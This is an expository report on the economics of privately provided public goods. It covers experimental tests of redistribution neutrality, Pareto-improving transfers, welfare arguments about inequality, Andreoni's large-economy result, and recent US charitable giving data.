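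Participants also adjusted too little in the experiment with the small redistribution. Everyone gained or lost 5 tokens and should have changed their gift by 5. When endowments became unequal, participants who became poorer cut their gifts by 4.5 on average, while those who became richer added only 2.5. The 2009 paper found this difference statistically significant, but the published version of *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes it as insignificant. When endowments became equal, the former rich cut their gifts by 3.7 and the former poor added 2.7. Total giving stayed roughly constant because the increases and decreases, though both too small, partly cancelled out.

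Both Montpellier experiments are an easier test of neutrality than the one in the 1996 study, because a participant's best gift depends only on their own endowment. Nobody has to respond to what others give, as people must in the five-person example and in the experiment by Chan and colleagues. The Montpellier payoffs also make the predicted effect of the large redistribution unusually strong, because contributors should give away every extra token. With half-and-half tastes, the same change in endowments would raise total provision by only 7.3.

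The prediction about who gives failed clearly. In the experiment with the large redistribution, each unequal group should have had two contributors and two non-contributors. Of the 16 groups that experienced a redistribution, only one had exactly two members who gave nothing throughout the ten unequal rounds. Even when Rouaix and colleagues counted anyone who gave nothing in at least half of the rounds as a non-contributor, only four groups matched the prediction.

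Part of the explanation may be that participants cannot give less than zero. If the best gift is 7, mistakes can go in either direction and may cancel out, but if it is zero, every mistake is a positive gift. This limit cannot explain why poor participants also gave too much when their predicted gift was 2 and they could have given less. Maurice and colleagues suggest that poor participants face a sharper conflict between their own interest and the group's. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, while each participant does best by keeping 13 tokens, which is 87% of a poor participant's endowment but 52% of a rich one's.

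Poor participants can be generous even when the model predicts that nobody will give. Buckley and Croson (2006), in *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, studied nine groups of four, in which two members had 25 tokens per round and two had 50. Each token in the group account returned half a token's value to every member, so a selfish participant would give nothing at any endowment. The poor members gave about as many tokens as the rich ones, or about twice the share of their endowment. Inequality does not seem to raise total giving in games of this type. Rouaix and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 27 experiments by Jennifer Zelmer (2003), which found that unequal endowments reduced contributions. Because the model predicts zero giving in these games under any distribution, they do not test its claim that inequality can raise provision. They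 do suggest that inequality can discourage giving for reasons outside the model.

How the inequality came about may affect how much people give. In the experiment with the large redistribution, participants who became poor after ten equal rounds gave 1.2 tokens on average. Poor participants in control groups that had been unequal from the start gave 2.6 in the same rounds. Both sets of poor participants had the same endowments and payoffs, so the model predicts no difference. Rouaix and colleagues suggest that the lower gifts may have been a protest against the new distribution, but they caution that they did not design the experiment to isolate this reaction.

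## When shifting wealth to the rich raises welfare

Moving money from non-contributors to a contributor raises total provision, sometimes by enough to benefit the people who lose the money. Cornes and Sandler (2000), in *Pareto-Improving Redistribution and Pure Public Goods*, showed that the transfer can be a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

### Transfers that leave everyone better off

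Suppose one person has wealth of 100, several others have 40 each, and everyone's wellbeing is their private consumption x times the total amount of the public good G. The richest person gives 50. The others give nothing once G reaches 40, so each of them has a wellbeing of 40 × 50 = 2,000. Now suppose each of them transfers 1 to the richest person, who spends half of the money on the public good.

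| Number of non-contributors | Total provision afterwards | Wellbeing of each non-contributor | Wellbeing of the contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any transfer | 50 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 1,969.5 | 2,550 |
| 2 | 51 | 1,989 | 2,601 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 2,008.5 | 2,652 |
| 10 | 55 | 2,145 | 3,025 |

With one or two non-contributors, those who pay are worse off. With three or more, everybody gains.

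No non-contributor would make this transfer alone, because giving up 1 to gain half a unit of the public good would reduce their wellbeing to 1,969.5. Each would also prefer to let the others pay. If two of the three hand over 1 each, the third has a wellbeing of 40 × 51 = 2,040, compared with 2,008.5 from joining in. The transfer therefore has the same free-rider problem as the public good itself, and it needs a tax or a binding agreement.

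Cornes and Sandler name three conditions that favour such an improvement: there are many non-contributors, they value the public good highly, and contributors' gifts respond strongly to their income. The example meets all three. When G is 50, someone with 40 would give up 40/50 = 0.8 of a unit of private consumption for one more unit of the public good. If three people each pay 1, provision rises by 1.5, which is worth about 1.2 to each payer, more than the payment. If only two pay, provision rises by 1, which is worth 0.8 to each, less than the payment.

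The five-person example fails this test for two reasons. Provision rises by only a third of what the two contributors receive, and two of the three non-contributors are very poor. People with little private consumption will not give up much of it for more of the public good. If each non-contributor pays 5, all three lose. The wellbeing of the person with 40 falls from 2,133 to 2,042, and that of the person with 10 falls from 533 to 292.

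The gain also depends on the size of the transfer. With three non-contributors, each is best off when all three pay about 3.3, and the gain is gone at 6.7. With ten, the best payment is 15 each.

### Starting from equality

Iritani and Yamamoto show how a transfer of this kind can make everyone better off even when everybody gives at the start. Take four people with 60 each and the same tastes as before. Each gives 12, total provision is 48, and everyone has a wellbeing of 48 × 48 = 2,304. Moving 12 from each of three people to the fourth changes neither total provision nor anyone's wellbeing, but it leaves the fourth as the only contributor. Moving another 8 from each of the three leaves them with 40 each and the fourth with 120, and total provision rises to 60. The three now have a wellbeing of 2,400 and the fourth has 3,600, so all four are better off than under equality.

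A tax would raise welfare more than inequality does here. If the government took 30 from each of the four people with 60 and bought 120 units of the public good, everyone would have a wellbeing of 30 × 120 = 3,600. The three poorer people would gain far more from this than from enriching the fourth, and the fourth would be no worse off than under the unequal distribution. The case for the unequal distribution therefore depends on the group being unable to organise or enforce such a tax.

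*Improving Public Good Supply and Income Equality* (Buchholz and Rübbelke, 2020) makes a similar comparison for 16 people who are less willing to substitute between private consumption and the public good. If they share a total wealth of 1,700 equally, they together provide 100 units of the public good and each keeps 100 for private consumption. If one person has 680 and the others have 68 each, the rich person alone provides 340 units, and everyone is better off than under equal sharing.

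The 16 people would provide the same amount under equality if they cooperated fully and each paid a price per unit equal to what a unit was worth to them. But each would then keep 85, whereas the 15 poorer people have only 68 each under the unequal distribution. Buchholz and Rübbelke argue that people might still choose the unequal distribution in advance if they expected cooperation to collapse.

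The person who receives the money need not be rich. Okazaki (2013), in *Voluntary Contribution of Public Goods and Income Equality*, constructs a case in which people have different tastes and a Pareto improvement makes wealth more equal. For example, suppose a person with 60 wants to spend two-thirds of full income on the public good, while two people with 80 each want to spend only a third. The person with 60 gives 40, and the other two are just at the threshold where they give nothing. At that threshold, they value a unit of the public good as highly as a unit of private consumption. If each of them hands over 1 to the person with 60, provision rises by 1.33, so all three gain.

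Okazaki also proves that, starting from this kind of boundary, a small transfer can make everyone better off only if the contributor spends more than 1/n of an extra unit of income on the public good, where n is the number of non-contributors. In a two-person economy, n is 1, so the contributor would have to spend more than the whole unit. That is impossible when private consumption is a normal good, so a small transfer must leave one of the two people worse off.

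### Why full equality does not maximise welfare

A transfer that harms someone may still raise social welfare, which combines everyone's utility into one number. *In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) proved that if people have identical tastes, full equality never maximises welfare. Welfare is higher with enough inequality to make some people stop giving.

The two-person example with total wealth of 120 shows why. Adding up utilities requires a scale, and here each person's utility is the square root of xG, so doubling both goods doubles utility. The scale doesn't affect anyone's choices.

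| Wealth | Total provision | Utility of each person | Summed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 40 | 40 and 40 | 80 |
| 80 and 40 | 40 | 40 and 40 | 80 |
| 90 and 30 | 45 | 45 and 36.7 | 81.7 |
| 94.6 and 25.4 | 47.3 | 47.3 and 34.6 | 82.0 |
| 106.7 and 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 and 26.7 | 80 |
| 120 and 0 | 60 | 60 and 0 | 60 |

Transfers between the two people are neutral as long as both give, so summed utility stays the same. When wealth is split 80 and 40, the poorer person stops giving, and further transfers to the richer person at first raise the sum. It peaks at about 95 and 25, and beyond 107 and 13 it is lower than under equality.

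The kink appears at 80 and 40 because the poorer person no longer gives anything, so each further unit transferred to the richer person comes out of the poorer person's private consumption. The richer person spends half of that unit on their own consumption and half on the public good, which both people enjoy. The poorer person's private consumption falls by one unit, but the richer person gains half a unit of private consumption and both people gain half a unit of the public good, which adds up to one and a half units. At the kink both people value all these units equally, so summed utility rises.

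Ley's survey of the BBV model gives a proof for other welfare measures. The two people are equally well off at the kink, so any smooth measure that treats them alike gives equal weight to small changes in their utilities. Just past the kink, a transfer raises the richer person's utility by more than it lowers the poorer person's (0.5 against 0.25 per unit transferred in the example), so welfare rises.

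The result is little guide to how much inequality is best, since that depends on the utility scale and the welfare measure. If utility were x times G without the square root, the sum of utilities would be 3,200 at equality and 3,600 when one person owned everything. If welfare were the product of the two square-root utilities, which puts more weight on the worse-off person, the best distribution of wealth would be 90 and 30.

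### Where the argument for inequality fails

Some welfare measures, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, count only the utility of the worst-off person. Ley points out that under these measures, any transfer beyond the kink in the two-person case lowers welfare, because the poorer person loses. This objection does not apply to Pareto improvements, as in the four-person example, where the unequal distribution is better even for the poorest.

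The argument also fails if people can use private consumption and the public good only in fixed proportions. Suppose utility is the smaller of x and G. When wealth is split 80 and 40, both people still have a utility of 40. At 90 and 30, the richer person has 45, but the poorer person has only 30, because the extra public good is useless without matching private consumption. The sum of utilities falls from 80 to 75.

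The argument still holds when people have a weak taste for the public good, but it supports less inequality. If both people would spend only a tenth of full income on the public good, the poorer one stops giving when wealth is 63.2 and 56.8, which is much closer to equality than with half-and-half tastes. The product of their utilities is highest at 66 and 54, compared with 90 and 30 for half-and-half tastes. Dasgupta (2009) proves in *Why Praise Inequality?* that any given amount of inequality can be too much under some tastes. So nobody can use the 1997 result to defend a society's existing inequality without knowing people's tastes.

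Dasgupta's other objection concerns impure public goods, which also give the donor a private benefit, such as a warm glow. He shows that full equality can be best for these goods. Dasgupta and Kanbur (2008), in *Should Egalitarians Expropriate Philanthropists?*, represent the private benefit by counting another person's gift as only a fraction of one's own. Following their form of utility, suppose the fraction is a half and utility is the fourth root of the product of private consumption and the public good as the person values it. Summed utility is 12.00 when two people have 60 each and 11.95 when they have 80 and 40. If the good were pure, the same utility function would give 12.65 at equality and 12.77 at 90 and 30.

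The difference arises because donors no longer end up equally well off. When wealth is split 80 and 40, both people still give, but the richer one keeps 42.7 for private consumption and the poorer one 29.3. Even slight inequality therefore lowers welfare, whereas with a pure public good it has no effect until someone stops giving. This loss rules out gains from greater inequality only if the private benefit of giving is large enough. If another person's gift counts for 90% as much as one's own, summed utility is 12.54 at equality and 12.57 at 85 and 35, so some inequality is still better.

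### Several public goods

With more than one public good, equality can be best even when the goods are pure. Itaya and Mizushima (2016) study two people and two goods in *Should Income Inequality be Praised?* If they have identical tastes, the 1997 result still holds, so welfare rises when the poorer person becomes too poor to give to either good. If their tastes differ, they may fund different goods when their wealth is similar, and transfers between them are no longer neutral.

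For example, suppose two people share 120 and each has a favourite cause. Each wants to spend equal amounts on private consumption and their own favourite cause, and half as much on the other person's favourite. The table uses a scale on which a person's utility doubles when they have twice as much of everything.

| Wealth | Private consumption | Provision of each person's favourite cause | Who funds what | Summed utility |
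|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | Each person funds their own favourite | 60 |
| 80 and 40 | 40 and 20 | 40 and 20 | Each person funds their own favourite | 57.8 |
| 90 and 30 | 40 and 20 | 40 and 20 | The richer person funds both causes, the poorer one only their favourite | 57.8 |
| 100 and 20 | 40 and 20 | 40 and 20 | The richer person funds both causes alone | 57.8 |
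| 110 and 10 | 44 and 10 | 44 and 22 | The richer person funds both causes alone | 56.7 |

Between an equal split and 80–40, a transfer to the richer person moves money from one cause to the other, and summed utility falls. From 80–40 to 100–20, both people fund the poorer person's favourite cause, so transfers are neutral. Beyond 100–20, only the richer person gives, and further transfers raise summed utility very slightly at first and then lower it.

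Itaya, Mizushima and Myles (2025), in *Does Equal Income Maximize Social Welfare*, find this alternation of neutral and non-neutral regions more generally. They show that welfare is always highest in a non-neutral region. Welfare can have one local peak around equality and others at unequal distributions, and people's tastes determine how much inequality is best. This limits the 1997 paper's result to cases where a single public good, or identical tastes, rules out a peak around equality.

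### How giving changes the gap between rich and poor

So far, the question has been whether inequality helps to provide public goods. Dasgupta and Kanbur ask the reverse question of whether gifts from the rich reduce inequality. They published a later version of their paper as *Does Philanthropy Reduce Inequality?* (2011). They argue against the view that governments should redistribute less from rich people who give generously.

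A person's real income is the amount that would make them equally well off if they could use only the public goods they paid for themselves. For people who would then split their income equally between private consumption and the public good, it equals 2√(xG), where x is their actual private consumption and G is the total supply of the public good. The table compares real incomes in communities with different numbers of rich people, each with wealth of 100.

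| Number of rich people | Real income of each rich person | Real income of a person with 40 | Real income of a person with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 150 | 109.5 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 181.8 | 120.6 | 60.3 |

A single rich donor's giving greatly narrows the gap between the donor and everyone else. The gap with the person who has 40 falls from 60 to 10.6. But the gap between the two non-contributors grows from 30 to 44.7, because the public good is worth more to the one with more private consumption.

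When there are several rich people, each also benefits from the others' gifts, and benefits more than a poor person does. With three rich people, the gap between a rich person and the person with 10 is 95.2, more than the original 90. With ten rich people, even the gap with the person who has 40 is slightly larger than it was originally. Dasgupta and Kanbur argue, for example, that Warren Buffett's $31 billion donation to the Gates Foundation may have benefited Bill Gates more than an average American who cared less about the foundation's work.

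These results concern absolute gaps. In the table, the ratio of a poorer person's income to a rich person's is higher for real income than for money income. Dasgupta and Kanbur find that the effect on relative inequality depends on tastes, so whether philanthropy reduces inequality depends partly on how inequality is measured.

They also show that redistribution to the poor can work better when the rich are donors. Suppose three people have 100 and three have 10, and each rich person gives 1 to a poor person. Total provision falls from 75 to 74.3, but a poor person's real income rises from 54.8 to 57.2. The gap between rich and poor shrinks by 3.9 in real income but only 2 in money. This transfer is the opposite of the one Cornes and Sandler describe. It helps because these non-contributors are so poor that extra private consumption is worth much more to them than extra public goods.

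### Rich donors who care about the poor

If donors also care about how well off other people are, they may provide too much of the public good when the poor give nothing. Banerjee (2025), in *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*, shows this by comparing voluntary giving with the choice of a planner who maximises the sum of everybody's utility. Provision is still too low if everyone gives.

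Suppose two people have wealth of 110 and 10, divide their spending equally between private consumption and the public good when they think only of themselves, and value the other person's utility half as much as their own. In Banerjee's model, which uses logarithmic utility, the richer person provides 66 units of the public good and keeps 44. The planner would provide only 60 and leave each person 30 for private consumption. The richer person gives more than that because they can help the poorer one only through the public good, even though money would help the poorer person more.

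Allowing the richer person to give money directly to the poorer person eliminates overprovision. The richer person then gives 10, provides 60 units of the public good and keeps 40. The poorer person's private consumption doubles to 20, still below the planner's 30.

Private transfers of this kind also remove the gain from making the poor poorer. If the government took 5 from the poorer person and gave it to the richer one, the richer person would hand over 15 instead of 10. Itaya and Mizushima also find, for two public goods, that once the poorer person is poor enough to receive such help, taking money from them no longer changes welfare.

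## Andreoni's result that only the richest give in a large economy

In the five-person example, two people give. Adding people tends to lower the share who give, because each newcomer who gives raises total provision, and with it the cutoff wealth w*. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) found that this share falls to zero as the population grows without limit. Since most American households do give to charity, he concluded that the model has "little, if any, predictive power" for charity and that economists must add other motives for giving.

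### The derivation

The simplest version assumes that everyone has the same tastes. The textbook section *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* sets out the algebra, writing total provision in two ways and comparing the two expressions.

1. Each contributor gives whatever they have above the cutoff, so total provision is the sum of these excesses:

   G = sum of (w − w*) over everyone with more than w*

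2. The cutoff is also the amount that a contributor keeps for private consumption when total provision is G, and it rises with G. Each cutoff therefore goes with exactly one level of provision, G(w*). This function depends only on tastes and not on the size of the population. With half-and-half tastes, G(w*) is simply w*.

3. The two descriptions must agree. Setting them equal and dividing by the population, N, gives

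   G(w*)/N = (1/N) × sum of (w − w*)

The left side is the average gift per member of the population. The right side is the average excess over the cutoff, counting zero for everyone below it.

4. Now let N grow while the distribution of wealth, including the maximum wealth W, stays the same. The cutoff stays below W, since otherwise nobody would give. Total provision therefore stays below G(W), which is a fixed number, and the left side shrinks to zero as N grows. The right side must shrink to zero too. But at any fixed cutoff below W, a fixed share of people are above it, and their average excess doesn't shrink. The cutoff must therefore keep rising towards W.

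Suppose 10,000 people put equal weight on private consumption and the public good, and their wealth is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone with wealth above a cutoff gives the excess, and in equilibrium the total given equals the cutoff. If the cutoff were 90, a tenth of them would give an average of 5, for a total of 5,000, which is far more than 90. If the cutoff were 99, a hundred people would give an average of 0.5, for a total of 50, which is less than 99. The total equals the cutoff at about 98.6.

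The share of people who give goes to zero because the wealth cutoff for giving rises and fewer people are above it. Total provision approaches G(W). If others provided this amount, even the richest person would have no reason to give.

Total provision approaches this limit from below. Andreoni and McGuire prove that adding people to an economy cannot reduce provision.

### A population with evenly spread wealth

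With wealth spread evenly from 0 to 100, the share of people above the cutoff is (100 − w*)/100, and their average gift is (100 − w*)/2. Half-and-half tastes make total provision equal to the cutoff, so the equilibrium condition is

w* = N × (100 − w*)²/200

| Population | Contributing share | Number of contributors | Total provision | Richest person's gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 3.6 | 64.2 | 35.8 |
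| 100 | 13% | 13 | 86.8 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 44 | 95.6 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 140 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 1,413 | 99.9 | 0.14 |

Wealth is distributed continuously in the table, which is why it contains fractions of a person. With ten people whose wealth is 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, four give and total provision is 64, which is close to the first row.

As the population N grows, the share of people who contribute falls towards zero, but the number of contributors rises roughly as the square root of 2N. According to Faias and colleagues' summary of Andreoni's result, only the richest consumer contributes when the population is large. That is too strong for this example, in which about 1,400 people out of a million give. They all have between 99.86 and 100, so "only the richest" here means people in a narrow range at the top of the distribution.

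Even these people give very little. The richest person, who has 100, would provide 50 if nobody else gave, but gives only 0.14 in a population of a million. All million people together provide only twice as much as the richest would provide alone. With these tastes, the efficient amount is half of total wealth, which is 250 for ten people and 25 million for a million. Voluntary giving supplies about a quarter of the efficient amount for ten people and 0.0004% for a million.

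Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, list the prediction that "only a sliver of the population" gives among the model's "absurd conclusions". The prediction that average giving goes to zero holds more generally than the prediction that few people give. If everyone has wealth of 60 and weights private consumption and the public good equally, each person gives 60/(N + 1). Everyone gives however large the population is, though in a population of a million each gift is only about 0.00006. The contributing share goes to zero only if wealth differs at the top, so that no fixed fraction of the population ties for richest.

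### Crowding out in a large economy

With half-and-half tastes, n contributors offset all but 1/(n + 1) of a small grant from outside the group. In the evenly spread population, contributors offset 78% of the grant when there are ten people, 93% when there are a hundred and 99.93% when there are a million.

A tax on everybody has almost the same effect, even though non-contributors pay most of it (99.86% of an equal tax in a population of a million). Bergstrom, Blume and Varian had shown that crowding out is incomplete when non-contributors pay part of a tax. Andreoni's finding is compatible with this result, because money taken from non-contributors does raise provision, but only by 1/(n + 1) per unit, which becomes very small when there are many contributors. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, nevertheless write that Andreoni's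 finding "contradicted" it.

Crowding out is nearly complete only when the government spends a small sum, because private donors cannot cut their gifts below zero. The million people in the example give 99.9 in total. If the government taxes each person 1 and spends the million on the public good, private giving stops. Provision rises from 99.9 to a million, so the fall in private giving offsets only 0.01% of the spending.

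This limits what the result implies for public policy. In *Charitable Giving* (2007), Andreoni describes earlier work by Warr and by Russell Roberts as implying that government spending on charity is "largely ineffective". In a large economy where people care only about the total supply of the public good, that is true of a grant smaller than existing private gifts. But private gifts in such an economy are tiny compared with the efficient amount, so losing them would make little difference to a government trying to supply anything near that amount.

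### Redistribution in a large economy

Critics had dismissed the model because it seemed to imply that small redistributions of income have no effect on anything. In *Private Provision of Public Goods and the Failure of the Neutrality Property*, Fries, Golding and Romano (1991) replied that the conditions for this neutrality almost never hold in a large enough economy.

A transfer is neutral only if both people contribute. In the evenly spread population, the chance that two people chosen at random both contribute is about 13% with ten people, but only two in a million with a million people. Almost every transfer in a large population therefore changes somebody's private consumption.

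In a population of a million, however, moving one unit from a non-contributor to a contributor raises total provision by only 0.0007. Redistribution in a large economy therefore changes private consumption but has little effect on the public good unless it involves a great many people.

Faias and colleagues point out that in an economy with very few contributors, a transfer from everyone else to the contributors can be a Pareto improvement. Suppose each non-contributor in the population of a million pays 0.001, and the contributors share the proceeds equally. The contributors keep 99.93% of the money for private consumption, but total provision still rises from 99.86 to 100.57, or by 0.7%. A person with wealth of 50 gives up only 0.002% of their private consumption. If wellbeing is private consumption x times total provision G, only people with wealth below about 0.14 lose, and the government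 could exempt them.

The gain from such a wasteful transfer is so large because there was so little of the public good to begin with. If the government spent the same revenue directly on the public good, provision would rise to almost 1,000.

### Several types of taste

Andreoni's paper also covers populations in which people have different tastes. Andreoni and McGuire note that his method requires few taste types relative to the population, so that each type has many members.

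Each type's richest member has a free-rider-inducing supply, the level of total provision at which that member stops giving. Provision can never reach the highest of these levels, because nobody would give at that point, but it approaches that level as the population grows. If it stayed well below, a fixed share of the type with the highest level would give a fixed amount each, and their combined gifts would grow without limit. As provision passes each of the lower levels, the last givers of the corresponding type stop giving.

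Eventually, only the richest members of a single type give. Faias and colleagues report that Fries, Golding and Romano reached a similar conclusion in a slightly different model, in which only one type contributes once a finite economy is large enough.

The type that gives need not be the richest one. Suppose 1% of people are keen donors, who would spend half of their full income on the public good and whose wealth is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other 99% are lukewarm donors, who would spend only a fifth and whose wealth is spread evenly from 0 to 300. The richest keen donor stops giving when others provide 100, while the richest lukewarm donor stops when others provide 300 × 0.2/0.8 = 75.

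Once the population reaches 2,400, it has 24 keen donors, who can sustain a total of 75 by themselves. In any larger population, no lukewarm donor gives, although two-thirds of the lukewarm donors are richer than every keen donor. In a population of a million, the 10,000 keen donors give exactly as the population of 10,000 in the table does. About 140 of them give, or 0.014% of the million people, and none of the 140 is in the richest half of the million.

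How the theory should be tested depends on whether people have the same tastes. If they do, the model predicts that the richest people fund the public good. If tastes differ, it predicts that the funders are the richest of those who care most about the good, so finding many richer people who give nothing is not evidence against the model.

### When a few people are far richer than the rest

The derivation assumed a maximum wealth that stays the same as the population grows. Actual fortunes have no obvious ceiling, and a larger population is likely to include a larger fortune. The Pareto distribution, which economists often use for top wealth, has both features. Above some minimum, the share of people with more than a given wealth w is proportional to 1/w^k. The tail exponent k measures how quickly large fortunes become rare, and a lower k means a heavier tail. When k is 1.5, for example,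 about 35% of the people with more than w have more than 2w.

The following calculation is original to this report. Let s be the share of full income that everyone would like to spend on the public good.

- Under a Pareto distribution, people above the cutoff exceed it by w*/(k − 1) on average, so n contributors provide n × w*/(k − 1).
- Tastes require total provision to be w* × s/(1 − s).

Setting these equal cancels the cutoff and leaves

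expected number of contributors ≈ (k − 1) × s/(1 − s)

The population does not appear in this formula. If wealth is spread evenly up to a maximum, a larger population puts more people just below that maximum, so more people are nearly as rich as the richest person. Under a Pareto distribution, the typical ratio of the richest person's wealth to the second-richest person's stays the same however many people there are.

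The approximation is rough when the number of contributors is this small. With k at 1.5 and half-and-half tastes, it yields half a contributor, although at least one person always gives. The simplest case can be calculated exactly. The richest person, if giving alone, would contribute half their wealth. The second richest gives nothing if others contribute at least as much as the second richest owns. The richest therefore gives alone if they have at least twice as much as the next person. With k at 1.5, the probability of this is 2^(−1.5), or about 35%. Two people give in about 33% of cases and three or more in the remaining 32%, with an average of about two contributors.

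Giving is more concentrated when people care less about the public good. If everyone would spend only a tenth of full income on it, the richest person gives alone with a probability of about 85%. If everyone would spend nine-tenths, the formula gives an average of 4.5 contributors, which is somewhat below the true average.

With a heavy tail, total provision also no longer approaches a finite limit, as it does in Andreoni's result, because the largest fortunes keep growing with the population. When k is 1.5, a population a thousand times as large typically provides about a hundred times as much in total, so provision per person still falls to about a tenth.

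Crowding out also does not become nearly complete as the population grows. Cornes and Hartley show that the response of provision to contributors' wealth goes to zero as the number of contributors grows, but here that number stays small. A sole contributor who would spend half of any extra income on the public good offsets half of a small outside grant, and two such contributors offset two-thirds of it, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Weak tastes for the public good can still produce heavy crowding out, since a sole contributor who would spend only a tenth of extra income on it offsets 90% of a small grant.

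The concentration of giving among very few people is therefore a more robust prediction than nearly complete crowding out. It holds whether wealth is evenly spread or heavy-tailed, while crowding out approaches 100% only if the number of contributors keeps growing.

### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends on people valuing their gifts only for what they add to total provision. If giving also produces a warm glow, some people may keep giving however much others provide. Suppose a person's wellbeing is their private consumption multiplied by total provision and by their own gift. Someone with wealth of 60 would then give 40 if nobody else gave, and would never give less than 30, however much others provided. Everyone with any wealth gives, whatever the size of the population.

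Warm glow also changes crowding out in a large population. Ribar and Wilhelm find that with an infinite number of donors, crowding out is almost always either complete or zero, depending on which of two opposing effects dominates. As the number of donors grows, more people each offset part of any change, until together they offset all of it. But the total amount of the public good also grows, so an extra unit matters less to each donor and they give mainly for the warm glow. With the utility functions that economists usually choose, the second effect dominates and crowding out is zero. *Andreoni-McGuire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* restates the condition in terms of free riding. Crowding out is complete in a large economy if every person would stop giving at some finite level of provision, and zero if a non-negligible fraction of people would never stop.

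The model also treats everyone's gifts as perfect substitutes, because they all go to a single public good. Chung (2024) argues in *Differentiated Public Goods* that this assumption produces much of the free riding. In his model, people care about many causes but each has a favourite, and they care too little about the others to fund them, so they can free ride only on people who share their favourite. If the number of causes grows in step with the population, so that no more than 20 people share each favourite, at least the richest person in every group gives, and so at least 5% of the population contributes. If the population grows faster than the number of causes, the groups keep growing. In Chung's version with equally wealthy people, the share of wealth that each person gives then falls to zero, as in the older model.

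Step 2 of the derivation assumed that the amount people want does not depend on how many people there are. This fails if a larger population also creates a larger problem. Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, studies donors who pay partly to make up for damage they cause, such as buyers of carbon offsets. Each additional person adds to the damage as well as to the pool of donors, and average donations do not fall to zero as the economy grows. Echazu and Nocetti (2015), in *Charitable giving*, consider donors who care about many potential recipients of a good with a target level of provision, such as insecticide-treated bed nets. They conclude that altruism alone may explain more giving than economists had thought.

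The result that only the richest give depends on everyone facing the same cost of providing the public good. Suppose people put equal weight on private consumption and the public good. Someone with wealth of 60 who can provide the good at half the usual cost stops giving when total provision reaches 120, while someone with wealth of 100 who pays the full cost stops at 100. In a large population with varied costs, the contributors would be the people with the most wealth relative to their costs, and many of the richest might give nothing.

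The timing of gifts can change who gives. The two people with 60 each both give 20 when they choose at the same time. If one of them can commit to a gift first, that person does best by giving nothing. The other then gives 30, so the first person's wellbeing is 60 × 30 = 1,800 instead of 1,600, while total provision falls from 40 to 30. A rich person who can credibly refuse to give may therefore shift the cost to someone less wealthy.

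Finally, the model assumes that everyone knows about the public good and about what others give, but real charities have to find their donors. Name-Correa and Yildirim cite estimates that an average charity spends between 5% and 25% of its donations on fundraising, and in their model, people can give to a fundraising drive only once they know about it. The derivation then applies only to the people who know about the cause, who can be far fewer than those who benefit from it. If only a hundred people in the evenly spread population of a million have heard of a cause, and their wealth is also evenly spread, about 13 of them give. Total giving falls only from 99.9 to 86.8.

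## Why most households give anyway

Andreoni's 1988 paper compared the pure model, in which people care only about their private consumption and total provision, with three facts about American charity. More than 85% of households gave, although the model predicted that almost none would. Their gifts were also sizeable. An extra dollar of government grants did not reduce private giving by a dollar.

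Fewer households give than in the past, and a larger share of the money comes from the rich. Both trends bring giving closer to the model's prediction, but far more households still give than the model predicts.

### Who gives and who supplies the money

The Philanthropy Panel Study has followed more than 9,000 American households since 2000. According to Indiana University Indianapolis, two-thirds of households gave in 2000, 50.9% in 2018 and 46.9% in 2020. The average amount given per donor household rose in 2020, from $2,792 to $3,116.

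More recent surveys find higher participation. In AP-NORC's December 2025 poll of 1,146 adults, only 21% said their household had given nothing in the past year (*Most adults have donated to charities this year*, 2025). American Bible Society research found that 62% of Americans gave in 2025 (reported in Christianity Daily's *93% of Practicing Christians Donate to Charity, Far Outpacing National Giving Rate*). Part of the gap comes from very small gifts. In the AP-NORC poll, 22% of households had given between $1 and $50, so at most 57% had given more than that.

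Many of these donors are far from rich, so the pure model predicts that they would give nothing. AP-NORC found that 30% of adults with household incomes below $50,000 had given more than $100, and 11% had given at least $500.

The news from 2026 is mixed. GivingTuesday (2026), which organises an annual day of giving, counted a record 43 million American participants in December. But Schneid (2026) reports in *Is the Affordability Crisis Widening America's Giving Gap?* that fewer people gave in the first half of the year, and that non-donors most often said they couldn't afford to. Both findings can be true, since GivingTuesday's record covers a single day.

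Charities' own records also point to fewer donors. The Fundraising Effectiveness Project tracks gifts to more than 15,000 American non-profits. They raised 5% more money in 2025, but the number of donors fell by 3.6%, the fifth annual fall in a row, according to NonProfit PRO's *Fundraising Growth in 2025 Continues to Mask a Shrinking Donor Base*. In the second quarter of 2026, donations were 6.6% higher than a year earlier, but the number of donors for the year so far was down 1.6%, according to The NonProfit Times' *Data* (2026).

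The table gives the project's figures for the first quarter of 2026, from The NonProfit Times' *Fewer Donors, More Dollars, and Methodology Changes At FEP*.

| Amount given | Share of donors | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 57% | 2.4% |
| $101 to $500 | 28.9% | 6.1% |
| $501 to $5,000 | 11.8% | 17.1% |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | 2% | 27.5% |
| More than $50,000 | 0.3% | 46.9% |

The 2.3% of donors who gave more than $5,000 supplied 74% of the money. If everyone who gave $500 or less had stopped, these charities would have lost 86% of their donors but only 8.5% of the money.

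Giving was less concentrated in the past. The top 1% of donors accounted for 19% of contributions in 1960 and 44% in 2012, according to Econofact's *The Changing Landscape of Charitable Giving in the U.S* (2026). Living individuals supplied 80% of American giving in 1985, according to KBSI's *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (2026), but only 64% in 2025, or $394 billion of the $617 billion estimated in Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). The rest came from foundations (19%), bequests (10%) and corporations (7%). Jon Bergdoll, Giving USA's lead analyst, writes in Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) that bequests come mainly from the wealthiest Americans. The estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen alone paid out $3.1 billion in 2025.

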